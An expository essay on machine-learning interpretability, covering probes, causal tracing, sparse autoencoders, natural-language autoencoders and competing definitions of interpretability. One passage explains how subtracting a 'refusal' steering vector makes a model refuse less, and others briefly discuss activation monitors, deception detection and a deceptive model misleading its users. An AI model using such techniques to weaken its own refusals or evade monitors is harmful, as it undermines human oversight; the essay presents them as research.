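# Definitions of Interpretability and What Counts as Relevant Knowledge for an Application

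## What interpretability researchers extract from a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to find out what a trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs. The word also refers to a property of models. *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, defines this property as the degree to which people can understand how an AI system arrives at its decisions. The entry contrasts interpretable models with "black boxes", whose decision-making is opaque even to experts. The large neural networks behind today's chatbots are black boxes in this sense, although their developers can inspect every number inside them.

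A neural network takes in numbers that represent the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image, multiplies and adds them in a series of stages called layers, and outputs more numbers, such as a probability for every possible next word. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts with roughly random weights and repeatedly makes small adjustments to them so that the network's outputs on a huge set of examples get closer to the right ones. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

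Developers therefore choose the training procedure, but not the method by which the finished network does its job. In almost all cases they don't understand that method either, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know exactly what simple arithmetic each neuron (a single unit within a layer) performs, but not why all this arithmetic adds up to the behaviour they see. In one example from the review by Sharkey and colleagues, a small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. Researchers worked out only in retrospect that it used a technique built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person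 might.

### One prompt, layer by layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word.

To get there, the model first cuts the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that it works with. Here there are nine: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "the", "city", "of". Each token gets its own list of several thousand numbers, a vector. Every layer then adds two things to every vector. One is the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens (never from later ones). The other is the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately; the literature usually calls it an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. The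 formula in Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, comes down to a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Nine tokens and 28 layers make a grid of 252 vectors. The model computes its prediction from one of them, the last-layer vector for "of", so information about the Space Needle has to reach that vector from the tokens of the name. Anyone with a copy of GPT-J can print the whole grid, about a million numbers, but none of them is labeled "Seattle" or "building". Interpretability methods differ widely in how they turn this grid, or the weights that produced it, into something a person can use.

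### What comes out

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The Space Needle prompt gets nine scores, and a photograph gets one per pixel, usually drawn as a heat map. Many methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if one input number changed a little. Others mask parts of the input and record how the output changes. Hase and colleagues did something similar for another purpose when they added random noise to the tokens of the building's name, which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

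The figure shows that the name matters, but not what the network does with it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see this as the general limit of attribution. They add that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some have turned out to be insensitive to the model's weights. This insensitivity is a serious defect, because a heat map that would look the same for a different model can hardly explain this one.

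Researchers can use a probe to test whether a model's activations contain a particular kind of knowledge, such as where places are. A probe is a small classifier, or a small regression if the property is a quantity, trained on the activations to predict one property. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places around the world to the Llama-2 family of language models. They saved the activations at the last token of each name and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from them. On places left out of the training, the probe for the largest model explained about 91 per cent of the variation in position. For places within New York City, the figure was only 36 per cent.

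Such a map shows that someone can recover location from the activations, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may even have learned some of the geography itself. If the activations recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn from its training labels where each country lies, put every place at its country's centre, and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by withholding whole countries from the fitting. The error more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right position relative to the rest of the map, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark count this as weak evidence that the model represents space itself, which seems fair.

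Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn what it uses. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see or alter what the model does. Interventions often produce localisation results, which identify the parts of a network that carry a piece of information or produce a behaviour. In a procedure they call causal tracing, Meng and colleagues damaged the subject of a factual prompt with noise, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, restoring activations had the strongest effect in two areas. One was just before the output, as expected, and the other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which in the Space Needle prompt is the fragment "le". GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

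They also applied integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, to the internal states for the same prompts. The resulting maps were scattered and, unlike the localisation result, picked out neither the subject's last token nor the middle layers. The localisation result is better evidence of what the model relies on, since it comes from changing the activations and observing the effect on the answer, but it only identifies a location. Barez and colleagues point out that it leaves open how the model computes the information there, and that large networks often hold the same information in several places.

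Nor does a place have a meaning yet. The obvious unit to look for meanings in is the single neuron, but many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

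where h is the original activation vector, ĥ is the version rebuilt from the dictionary, and z is the list of strengths with which each feature enters. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term punishes using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily that counts.

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of thousands or even millions of unnamed directions in the space of activations, called features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or another model then labels a feature by looking at the inputs where it is most active and noting what they have in common. A label such as "Seattle landmarks" is therefore a hypothesis about the feature. The case for using these features instead of neurons is weaker than it used to look. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues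 (2026) found that the neurons in feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace which units cause a model's outputs.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers collect the model's activations for a set of requests it refuses and a matched set it answers, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v. While the model runs, they replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α makes the model refuse more, and a negative α makes it refuse less. When this works, it is good evidence that the direction influences refusal but poor evidence about how refusal comes about, because the added vector may disturb several features at once,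 and a vector that works on one model or set of prompts may fail on another.

Most people could not use any of this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of the company's earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, were "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". The newest kind of output is a plain English description of what an activation contains. In the method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one copy of the language model turns an activation into text, and another copy has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. When the researchers applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet,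 the text named "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model reached the end of the line.

Such accounts are easy to read but can be wrong. The training score measures reconstruction, so it rewards truth only when truth helps reconstruction. In one example from Anthropic, an account attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. A reader can catch that kind of mistake by looking at the prompt. A false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch, so the company's researchers look for themes that recur across many accounts and try to confirm them by other methods. Barez and colleagues also worry that a model used to put activations into words may reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and then explain the prompt rather than the activation.

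Work on these faults is recent. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and extended the method to draw on several layers and token positions at once. They tested the accounts on auditing tasks, such as finding out whether a hint had misled a model. Scores on every test rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of the auditing scores. An account can apparently improve on its own training measure while becoming less useful to an auditor.

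### Three questions behind the work

The variety has a history. Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three overlapping threads, each with its own aim.

One approach is to build models that people can read. Much early work used models small or simple enough for a person to follow, such as decision trees and linear models, and researchers still pursue the idea. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, has to route its computation through concepts that people chose beforehand. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy drops when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. This approach doesn't help anyone who has to work with existing models such as GPT-J or Claude as they are.

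Most feature attributions explain why a model made a particular decision, a question that became pressing as networks grew too large to read. Each explanation applies to one input and may not hold for the next.

A researcher may also want to know how a model solves a general class of problems, such as how GPT-J completes statements of fact, with the Space Needle as one example among a thousand. This research is mostly called mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Researchers disagree about what it includes. Sharkey and colleagues count probes as part of it, but Barez and colleagues require interventions that support a causal claim, which excludes a probe on its own. By that standard, Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world in Llama-2 would not qualify, though their further experiments intervening on individual neurons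 might.

For the same nine tokens, researchers could produce a row of scores, a latitude and longitude, a position in a grid, a direction with a tentative label, a vector to add, or a partly false paragraph of English, and they call all of these interpretations. It is hard to say which is best without knowing who wants it. An engineer who needs to correct an outdated fact in a model may want the position in the grid. A person whose loan application was rejected by a model has no use for that position and would probably ask which entries on the form counted against them. One influential definition describes interpretability as extracting relevant knowledge from a model, and the relevant knowledge is different for these two people.

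## The definition of interpretability as extracting relevant knowledge

By 2019, it was unclear what the many outputs called interpretations had in common or how to choose between them. To try to clear this up, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, define interpretable machine learning as "the extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model". The knowledge must concern relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". Their definition also covers what others call explainable, intelligible or transparent machine learning.

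### The clauses

The requirement of extraction rules out little on its own. In the most general sense, interpreting data means extracting any kind of information from them, and Murdoch and colleagues point out that this would cover everything from designing an experiment to plotting its results. They narrow this to information extracted from a machine-learning model. The information can take any form, such as a picture, a sentence or an equation, so a printout of GPT-J's million activations would also meet this part of the definition.

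Murdoch and colleagues call knowledge relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen problem". A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different knowledge from an engineer who suspects that an image classifier discriminates by race. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. Murdoch and colleagues add that these interpretations should be consistent with each other, so the audience affects only which facts are worth extracting.

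The definition in an earlier draft, *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), covered only relationships contained in data. The model was a tool for studying something else, such as genes or arctic clouds. Yet the draft already included the example of the engineer checking for discrimination, whose question is about the classifier itself. The article published in October added the last clause, "or learned by the model".

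One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. Researchers trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die within 60 days, so that hospitals could give priority to those most at risk. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had died less often because they received aggressive care. A hospital that relied on the model would have given them lower priority. The researchers noticed the problem because they had chosen a type of model whose parts they could plot and read one at a time. The relationship was both contained in the data and learned by the model, but it would have misled anyone who took it for a fact about the disease.

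### Three criteria and a trade-off

Murdoch and colleagues judge interpretations by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. If the fit is poor, anything extracted from the model is unlikely to be true of the world. The test data have to resemble the population of interest, since a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. A good average can also hide a high error rate in one group. Descriptive accuracy, which many authors call faithfulness, is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned.

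Errors can therefore arise between the data and the model, or between the model and the interpretation. This also explains how Murdoch and colleagues classify the methods. What they call model-based interpretation means building readable models. In one example, researchers used the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to build a list of seven if–then rules that predicted strokes with competitive accuracy. Descriptive accuracy is hardly an issue there, because the list is the model. Post hoc methods, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, are used to find out what a finished model has learned. They don't change the model's predictive accuracy, so they can only do better or worse on the other two criteria.

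A small, readable model may predict less well than a large network, but the large network is harder to describe correctly. Relevance is supposed to settle how to trade predictive accuracy against descriptive accuracy. Someone who audits a model for fairness may put descriptive accuracy first, because the audit is about the model. Someone who uses interpretations only to find better inputs for the next model will care more about predictive accuracy. Relevance therefore shows which kind of accuracy matters more, but not how much of the other to give up for it. A hospital still has to decide whether seven readable rules justify losing two points of predictive accuracy. Where a readable model predicts well enough, Murdoch and colleagues prefer it to a complex one with a post hoc explanation.

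They also require stability. An interpretation should stay much the same after small, reasonable changes to the data or the model, and they advise against interpreting any part of a model that fails this test. How much instability matters depends on what the user wants to know about. The stroke rules can change considerably when researchers retrain the model. That is acceptable to a doctor who only wants to understand the list in use on the ward, but it means a medical researcher can't treat the rules as findings about strokes. In a study of macaque vision, researchers fitted 18 different models to the responses of the same brain cells and produced one consensus picture of what excites each cell. They reasoned that a pattern that changes with the choice of model probably means little. High predictive accuracy can't replace such checks because, according to *Are machine learning interpretations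 reliable?* (2025), a method that predicts more accurately on one data set does not necessarily give more stable interpretations there.

### One hundred patients

An invented example shows how much the criteria can differ. A model predicts whether each of 100 patients has a disease, and it is right about 90 of them. Someone summarises the model in three rules, which give the same answer as the model for 80 patients. The rules could be right about as few as 70 patients or as many as 90, depending on how many of the model's errors they share.

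That depends on where the model's ten mistakes fall. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right whenever the rules and the model disagree. Let k be the number of the model's mistakes among the 20 patients on whom they disagree. The rules are right about those k patients. Among the other 80, the rules share the model's remaining 10 − k mistakes and are right about everyone else. This makes

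patients the rules get right = k + 80 − (10 − k) = 70 + 2k

Since k can be anything from 0 to 10, the rules are right about somewhere between 70 and 90 patients.

| | Rules copy all ten mistakes (k = 0) | Rules correct all ten mistakes (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the rules right | 0 | 10 |
| Rules right in total | 70 | 90 |

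When k is 10, the rules are as accurate as the model but give a different answer for one patient in five. Suppose one rule is that patients with a fever and a low blood count have the disease, and it covers exactly the ten patients the model got wrong. The rule is true of the data but false of the model, which answered no for all ten. When k is 0, a rule can describe the model correctly while being wrong about the patients.

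Anyone who checks the rules only against the patients' diagnoses will prefer the set that scores 90, although both sets match the model equally often. Even agreement with the model can overstate descriptive accuracy. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, the rules could use one and the model the other. The rules could then give the same answer as the model for all 100 patients and still be wrong about which input the model uses.

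### Who wants what from the model

The doctor is treating one patient, so an accuracy of 90 per cent is less useful to know than how often the model is right about similar patients. The rules are useful to the doctor only if they give the same answer as the model for this patient, because otherwise they can't be the reason for the model's answer.

The engineer checking for bias needs to know how the model behaves, including its mistakes. The engineer could start by listing the ten errors by sex and ethnic group, then test which inputs change the model's answer. The more accurate rules are worse for this purpose because they silently correct the model's mistakes. If all ten mistakes concerned patients of one ethnic group, those rules would hide the pattern the engineer is looking for.

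A biologist may not be interested in the model. The link between fever, blood count and the disease is worth investigating even though the model did not capture it. The biologist would want to check whether the link holds for new patients, then test it in an experiment.

These are guesses about people in three jobs, and studies of actual users complicate them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Where organisations already used explanations of individual predictions, the readers were mostly engineers debugging models they had built. People affected by the decisions seldom saw the explanations. The explanations often clashed with the judgment of experts in the field, some took too long to compute, and some risked revealing private data. Many organisations lacked a way to decide why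 they wanted an explanation. No interviewee reported deploying explanations of a model as a whole.

*DR-LabStack* (2026) cites a study by Cai et al. in which 21 pathologists working with an AI assistant for prostate cancer asked about the model's limitations and its designers' aims, as well as the reasons for individual results. The need for explanation varies with the decision. One nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that a prediction used to allocate beds needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which is easy to confuse with other lung diseases. Another thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes showing endoscopists where the lesion is, giving pathologists traceable evidence in the tissue, and telling patients plainly what the result means and whether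 it changes their options.

An interpretation can also be correct but not relevant to its audience. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) extend the three criteria, which Yu helped define, into a scheme with five tiers of evidence. In one of their cases, a language model reads pathology reports and assigns a prostate cancer score. The interpretation method finds a set of attention heads, the units within the model's attention steps, and then the words they attend to most. Urologists who reviewed these words found diagnostically relevant criteria among them. But the attention heads show how information flows through the model, not a medical rationale, and Sanchez and Yu see no clear evidence that clinicians can translate between the two. They give the method only partial marks, even at the lowest tier.

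A person's role is only a rough guide to what knowledge is relevant to them. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts people by their role towards the system, such as the operator who works with it, the executor who makes the decision and the person the decision is about. Its authors debated whether a doctor who takes advice from a model counts as an executor. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) instead describes people by what they know, their long-term goals and the tasks at hand. Interviews by Hoffman et al., reported in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), give a reason to do this. People took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own, so one person may belong to several audiences.

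One document also cannot always serve everybody. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that regulators and auditors may demand a formality that conflicts with the simplicity end users look for. These presentation requirements can conflict even when the facts in two interpretations are consistent, as Murdoch and colleagues hoped they would be.

### Causes in the world and causes in the network

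Murdoch and colleagues state that interpretability methods cannot verify whether the relationships they describe are causal. The asthma example shows why. A model trained on patient records learns which things occur together, and even a perfect description of that model can't replace an experiment. Researchers can still use such relationships to decide which experiments to run. Sanchez and Yu describe a study of an inherited heart disease in which iterative random forests identified combinations of genes that repeatedly appeared together in the model's decision paths. Laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions the method suggested.

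This is compatible with causal tracing, which tests what a model relies on for its answer, because causal tracing intervenes on the model and not on patients. Suppose someone changes the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and runs the pneumonia model again. The predicted risk falls, and since nothing else has changed, the asthma entry caused the fall. That is a sound causal claim about the model, but concluding that asthma lowers a patient's actual risk would be disastrous.

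Researchers can do the same with an activation inside a network. They have access to the whole system and can run it on the same input as often as they like, changing one number at a time. A hospital cannot return a patient to the same starting condition and try a different treatment. The remark by Murdoch and colleagues is therefore right about relationships in data, but it would be too strong as a statement about relationships inside a model. However, an intervention may push the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works.

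*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) recommends distinguishing three claims about a rule: that it matches the model, that it recovers the mechanism that generated the data, and that it still holds when someone intervenes. Only the first claim is true of the asthma rule.

### Where the definition is weak

The definition joins the data and the model with "or", so people can publish an interpretation without stating which one it is about. "Asthma lowers the risk" can be a correct report on a model, a correct summary of hospital records or a false medical claim, and each needs different evidence. People can easily fix this by saying what each interpretation is about, but the problem with relevance is more fundamental.

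Murdoch and colleagues admit that improvements in relevance are hard to measure. They regard an improvement as indisputable when someone uses the interpretation to solve a real problem. Otherwise, they suggest studies with human participants, who are often paid online workers and seldom the method's intended audience.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as information for a decision and measures how much it raises the average score. In the paper's medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and doing none scores a fixed value ε between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected score of p, so the doctor should do one whenever p is greater than ε. With ε at 0.5 and real hospital records, the best possible use of everything known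 about each patient raised the score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over that of a doctor who knew only how common the disease was.

Under this framework, an ideal reasoner who already has the patient's data and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from those two things and can't contain more information about the patient than they do. Its value comes entirely from helping people use information they would otherwise have missed. This supports the claim that relevance always depends on the audience.

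Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heat maps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heat maps of random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random heat maps have no descriptive accuracy, but they count as relevant if relevance means better decisions. This is a good reason to keep descriptive accuracy as a separate requirement. Measuring relevance by better decisions also requires a right answer and an agreed way of scoring, and a biologist exploring a data set for new ideas may have neither.

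Murdoch and colleagues never define "insight", so it's unclear from their definition whether the people with random heat maps gained any. Later versions of the definition tend to replace insight with usefulness. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, apply the definition to language models and explain relevant knowledge as knowledge that is useful for a particular problem and audience. For a programmer, this might be whatever helps to fit generated code into a project quickly, and for a doctor, whether to trust a prediction. Sanchez and Yu also write of usefulness for specific people with a specific task, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls for researchers to name the decisions they mean to support. Usefulness is easier to test than insight, but the two differ because someone can understand a model better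 without being able to act on that understanding.

The original article also specifies that the audience is human. Singh, one of its two lead authors, has since worked on models meant for AI readers. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents design small predictive models for other AI agents to read. To score a model's readability, the researchers give a language model only a text printout of it and ask, for example, what the printed model would predict for a certain input, or which input would produce a certain prediction. Among existing models, the most readable passed 69 per cent of these tests and the best predictor only 17 per cent. One of the new models passed 71 per cent and predicted almost as well as the best predictor. Data-analysis agents scored between 8 and 73 per cent higher on a benchmark when they could use the new models.

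Replacing "human audience" with "audience" would solve this, and it makes relevance somewhat easier to measure, since a machine can answer any number of test questions. The definition fits other cases less well. For example, Sharkey and colleagues describe monitors that would check a network's activations during use, much as content moderation systems check posts today. If such a monitor blocks an answer automatically, no one reads the information it extracted. One could count the person who set up the monitor as the audience, or accept that some interpretations work without giving anyone insight.

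### How much knowledge a goal requires

Murdoch and colleagues make relevance depend on the problem but give little help in working out what a given problem requires. Sharkey and colleagues are more specific about mechanistic research, distinguishing the field's goals by whether each requires better decomposition or better description, how much of the network and how wide a range of tasks researchers have to cover, and whether they must study training as well as the finished model.

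Decomposition means dividing a network into parts, and description means working out what each part does. A shallow description may only link a part to the inputs that activate it, while a deeper one explains how the part works with others to produce the output. Sharkey and colleagues think shallow descriptions could already be enough to flag signs of deception. A detector based on them might fail to distinguish the parts of a network that recognise deception in a text from the parts that cause the model to deceive, but if it flags both, it still catches the dangerous ones. Detecting when a model does something for an abnormal reason requires even less description. The detector has to identify separate mechanisms reliably, so that an unusual one stands out, but nobody has to know what that mechanism does.

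Changing a piece of knowledge is much more demanding, because an engineer has to isolate the mechanism that holds it and understand that mechanism well enough to alter it without side effects. Deleting knowledge is easier than editing it, but both may be harder than hoped if the mechanisms for different facts overlap.

Some goals require knowledge of the whole network. To argue that a model cannot explain how to make a biological weapon, researchers would have to identify all its components and show that none relates to such weapons. Basic descriptions of the components might be enough if the list is complete. The knowledge required also depends on the range of tasks. Monitoring for one kind of behaviour may require knowing only how the model handles a narrow set of inputs. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model's behaviour will have some property, has to hold for every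 input in a given range. Researchers have proved limits on the accuracy of a single-layer transformer on an artificial task, with great difficulty, and Sharkey and colleagues consider such proofs for large general systems well beyond the interpretability methods of early 2025.

For all of these, studying a finished model with fixed weights may be enough. To predict when a model will acquire a new ability, researchers also have to follow how its mechanisms change during training. Most of these requirements are estimates, because nobody can know exactly how much understanding it takes to verify a large model until someone has done it.

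Sharkey and colleagues also discuss a goal that returns to the older half of the definition, the relationships contained in data. In what they call microscope AI, scientists train a network on data and then examine the network to learn something new about the subject. This takes more than technical skill, because someone has to know the subject well enough to recognise that a pattern is new and important. Few scientists combine that knowledge with expertise in machine learning and interpretability.

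## Other definitions and what divides them

Researchers disagree about what kind of thing interpretability is. Murdoch and colleagues describe it as an activity, the extraction of knowledge. Others describe it as a property of the model, a relation between the model and people, a certain kind of explanation, or an ability that researchers gain. Suppose a company trains a probe on its language model's activations to flag prompts written to make the model break its rules. The probe is right almost every time, but nobody can say what it responds to. Whether this counts as interpretability depends on which definition one uses.

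### A property of the model

People often say that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked what this could mean and found that people use "interpretable" for several different ideas.

Some of these ideas concern transparency, roughly the opposite of being a black box. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from its inputs and weights to its prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning of its own, as in a decision tree where one step picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

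A linear model can therefore be transparent in one way and opaque in another. With thousands of inputs, nobody could simulate it. With heavily engineered inputs, its weights stop meaning anything to a reader. Even a weight that looks readable can mislead. In one of Lipton's examples, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. (Presumably people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine, so without those inputs the vaccine itself looks dangerous.)

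Lipton contrasts transparency with post hoc explanations, such as a heat map or a list of similar past cases, which can give a user useful information without showing how the model works. People also explain their own decisions post hoc, since nobody can follow the workings of a brain. Lipton doesn't favor either kind, but argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its objective and show that the explanation achieves it.

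Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole call for models people can read, rather than explanations of black boxes. She criticizes a common kind of explanation, a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the black box would be unnecessary, so the simpler model must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of them, a user can't tell which tenth.

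Like the rules for the hundred patients, an imitation can match a model's answers while relying on different inputs. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, but not race itself. An imitation that uses race could therefore give defendants the false explanation that the model predicted their rearrest because they are Black.

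Murdoch and colleagues accept that a readable model may predict less well than a large network. Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for readability, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules is equally accurate. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

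This is a strong case wherever such models exist, but nobody has found three rules that can replace GPT-J. The argument that explanations must be wrong also applies only to imitations of a whole model. A statement about part of a model can be incomplete without being false. Causal tracing results, for instance, hold even though they leave out nearly everything else the model does.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), a review for physicists, tries to define interpretability without any reference to subject matter. It uses "interpretability" for the structure of a model and "explainability" for the model's connection to scientific knowledge. Under these definitions, Newton's law of gravity is just as interpretable with a wrong value for the strength of gravity as with the right one. Cosmologists'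 formulas for the density of the dark matter haloes around galaxies are interpretable but not explainable, because cosmologists understand how each parameter changes the curve but can't explain why the curve has that shape.

Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. This measure is attractive because it depends only on the model and not on who reads it. But a short program can still be hard to understand. A pseudo-random number generator may take only a few lines of code, yet the review uses it as an example of something people could predict in principle but can't in practice.

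The review also calls interpretability subjective, because the designer or user decides what they can interpret. It ranks proprietary models last because outsiders cannot inspect them. That ranking depends on access, so the company's own engineers would rank the same model higher. The other accounts also refer to people. Lipton's "reasonable" time means reasonable for a human, and Rudin writes that an interpretable model usually has a form that makes it useful to someone or that respects known facts about the field. Rudin adds that there can't be a single definition for every field.

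### A relation to people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability in terms of human understanding, as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Later work, including *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), builds on this definition.

Their best argument is that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify the problem they want solved. Nobody needs an explanation of how a machine sorts letters by postal code, because mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that such systems work. An incomplete specification differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about where a missile is, which engineers can quantify and reason with. A bank that wants a fair model for loans may be unable to write down everything it means by "fair", so it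 can't simply train the model to be fair or measure whether it is. Someone has to understand how the model decides in order to judge whether it is fair. A year earlier, Lipton had also noticed that people ask for interpretations when accuracy on test data fails to capture something they care about, such as whether hiring decisions are ethical and legal.

If the purpose is to let a person judge, it makes little sense to call anything interpretable in isolation. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* quotes Mueller et al., who see explanation as an interaction between what someone offers, what the learner already believes, the situation, and the learner's goals, rather than as a property of a text or diagram.

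In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) later proposed making this interaction a conversation. They want language models to help people understand them over many turns, as a teacher would. The model tracks what the user knows and adjusts its explanations, so someone who has never studied string theory doesn't have to keep saying so. The user, in turn, gradually comes to understand the model better. Kim and colleagues value this understanding for its own sake as well as for tasks such as debugging, because they worry that people will fall behind as models improve.

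This approach depends on the model's cooperation, so Kim and colleagues think that methods for inspecting the internals may be a better fit for safety-critical work, where a deceptive model might mislead its user. They also suggest combining the two. Researchers could question a model while altering its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery, and check its answers against the effects of the changes. Conversational methods are harder to evaluate than heat maps because the user's replies are part of the method and each user has a different conversation.

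Definitions built on understandability also face the problem that people can understand things that are false. The random heat maps in the hotel-review experiment were presumably as easy to read as the real ones. In a philosophy article, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) address this by separating explanation from understanding. On their account, an explanation has to fit the world, whether or not anyone understands it. Extra complexity makes an explanation harder to follow but doesn't stop it from being an explanation, so even a huge network is explainable. They define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". For example, a hospital might start from a full account of how a network classifies mammograms and narrow it down to the part that concerns one patient.

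### A kind of explanation

By that standard, anyone with a copy of GPT-J can explain its answer about the Space Needle by recording every multiplication and addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a record the straightforward explanation. It is a formal proof that this input leads to this output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. They aim to define which explanations count as "mechanistic".

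The word "mechanistic" had become hard to use because it had several meanings. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four. In the narrowest technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it makes a causal claim, while a broader technical sense covers any exploration of a model's internals. The third sense refers to the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew up separately from the older group of researchers who interpreted language models. That older group has also adopted the label, so in the fourth sense it can mean the entire field. People may therefore call an experiment mechanistic because of what it shows or because of who ran it.

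In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict technical sense, a mechanistic explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. "Model-level" means that it explains the neural network rather than the product built around it. A chatbot also includes a procedure for choosing words from the network's probabilities, and often search tools or several models working together. An explanation based on the chatbot's written reasoning is therefore about the whole system rather than just the network.

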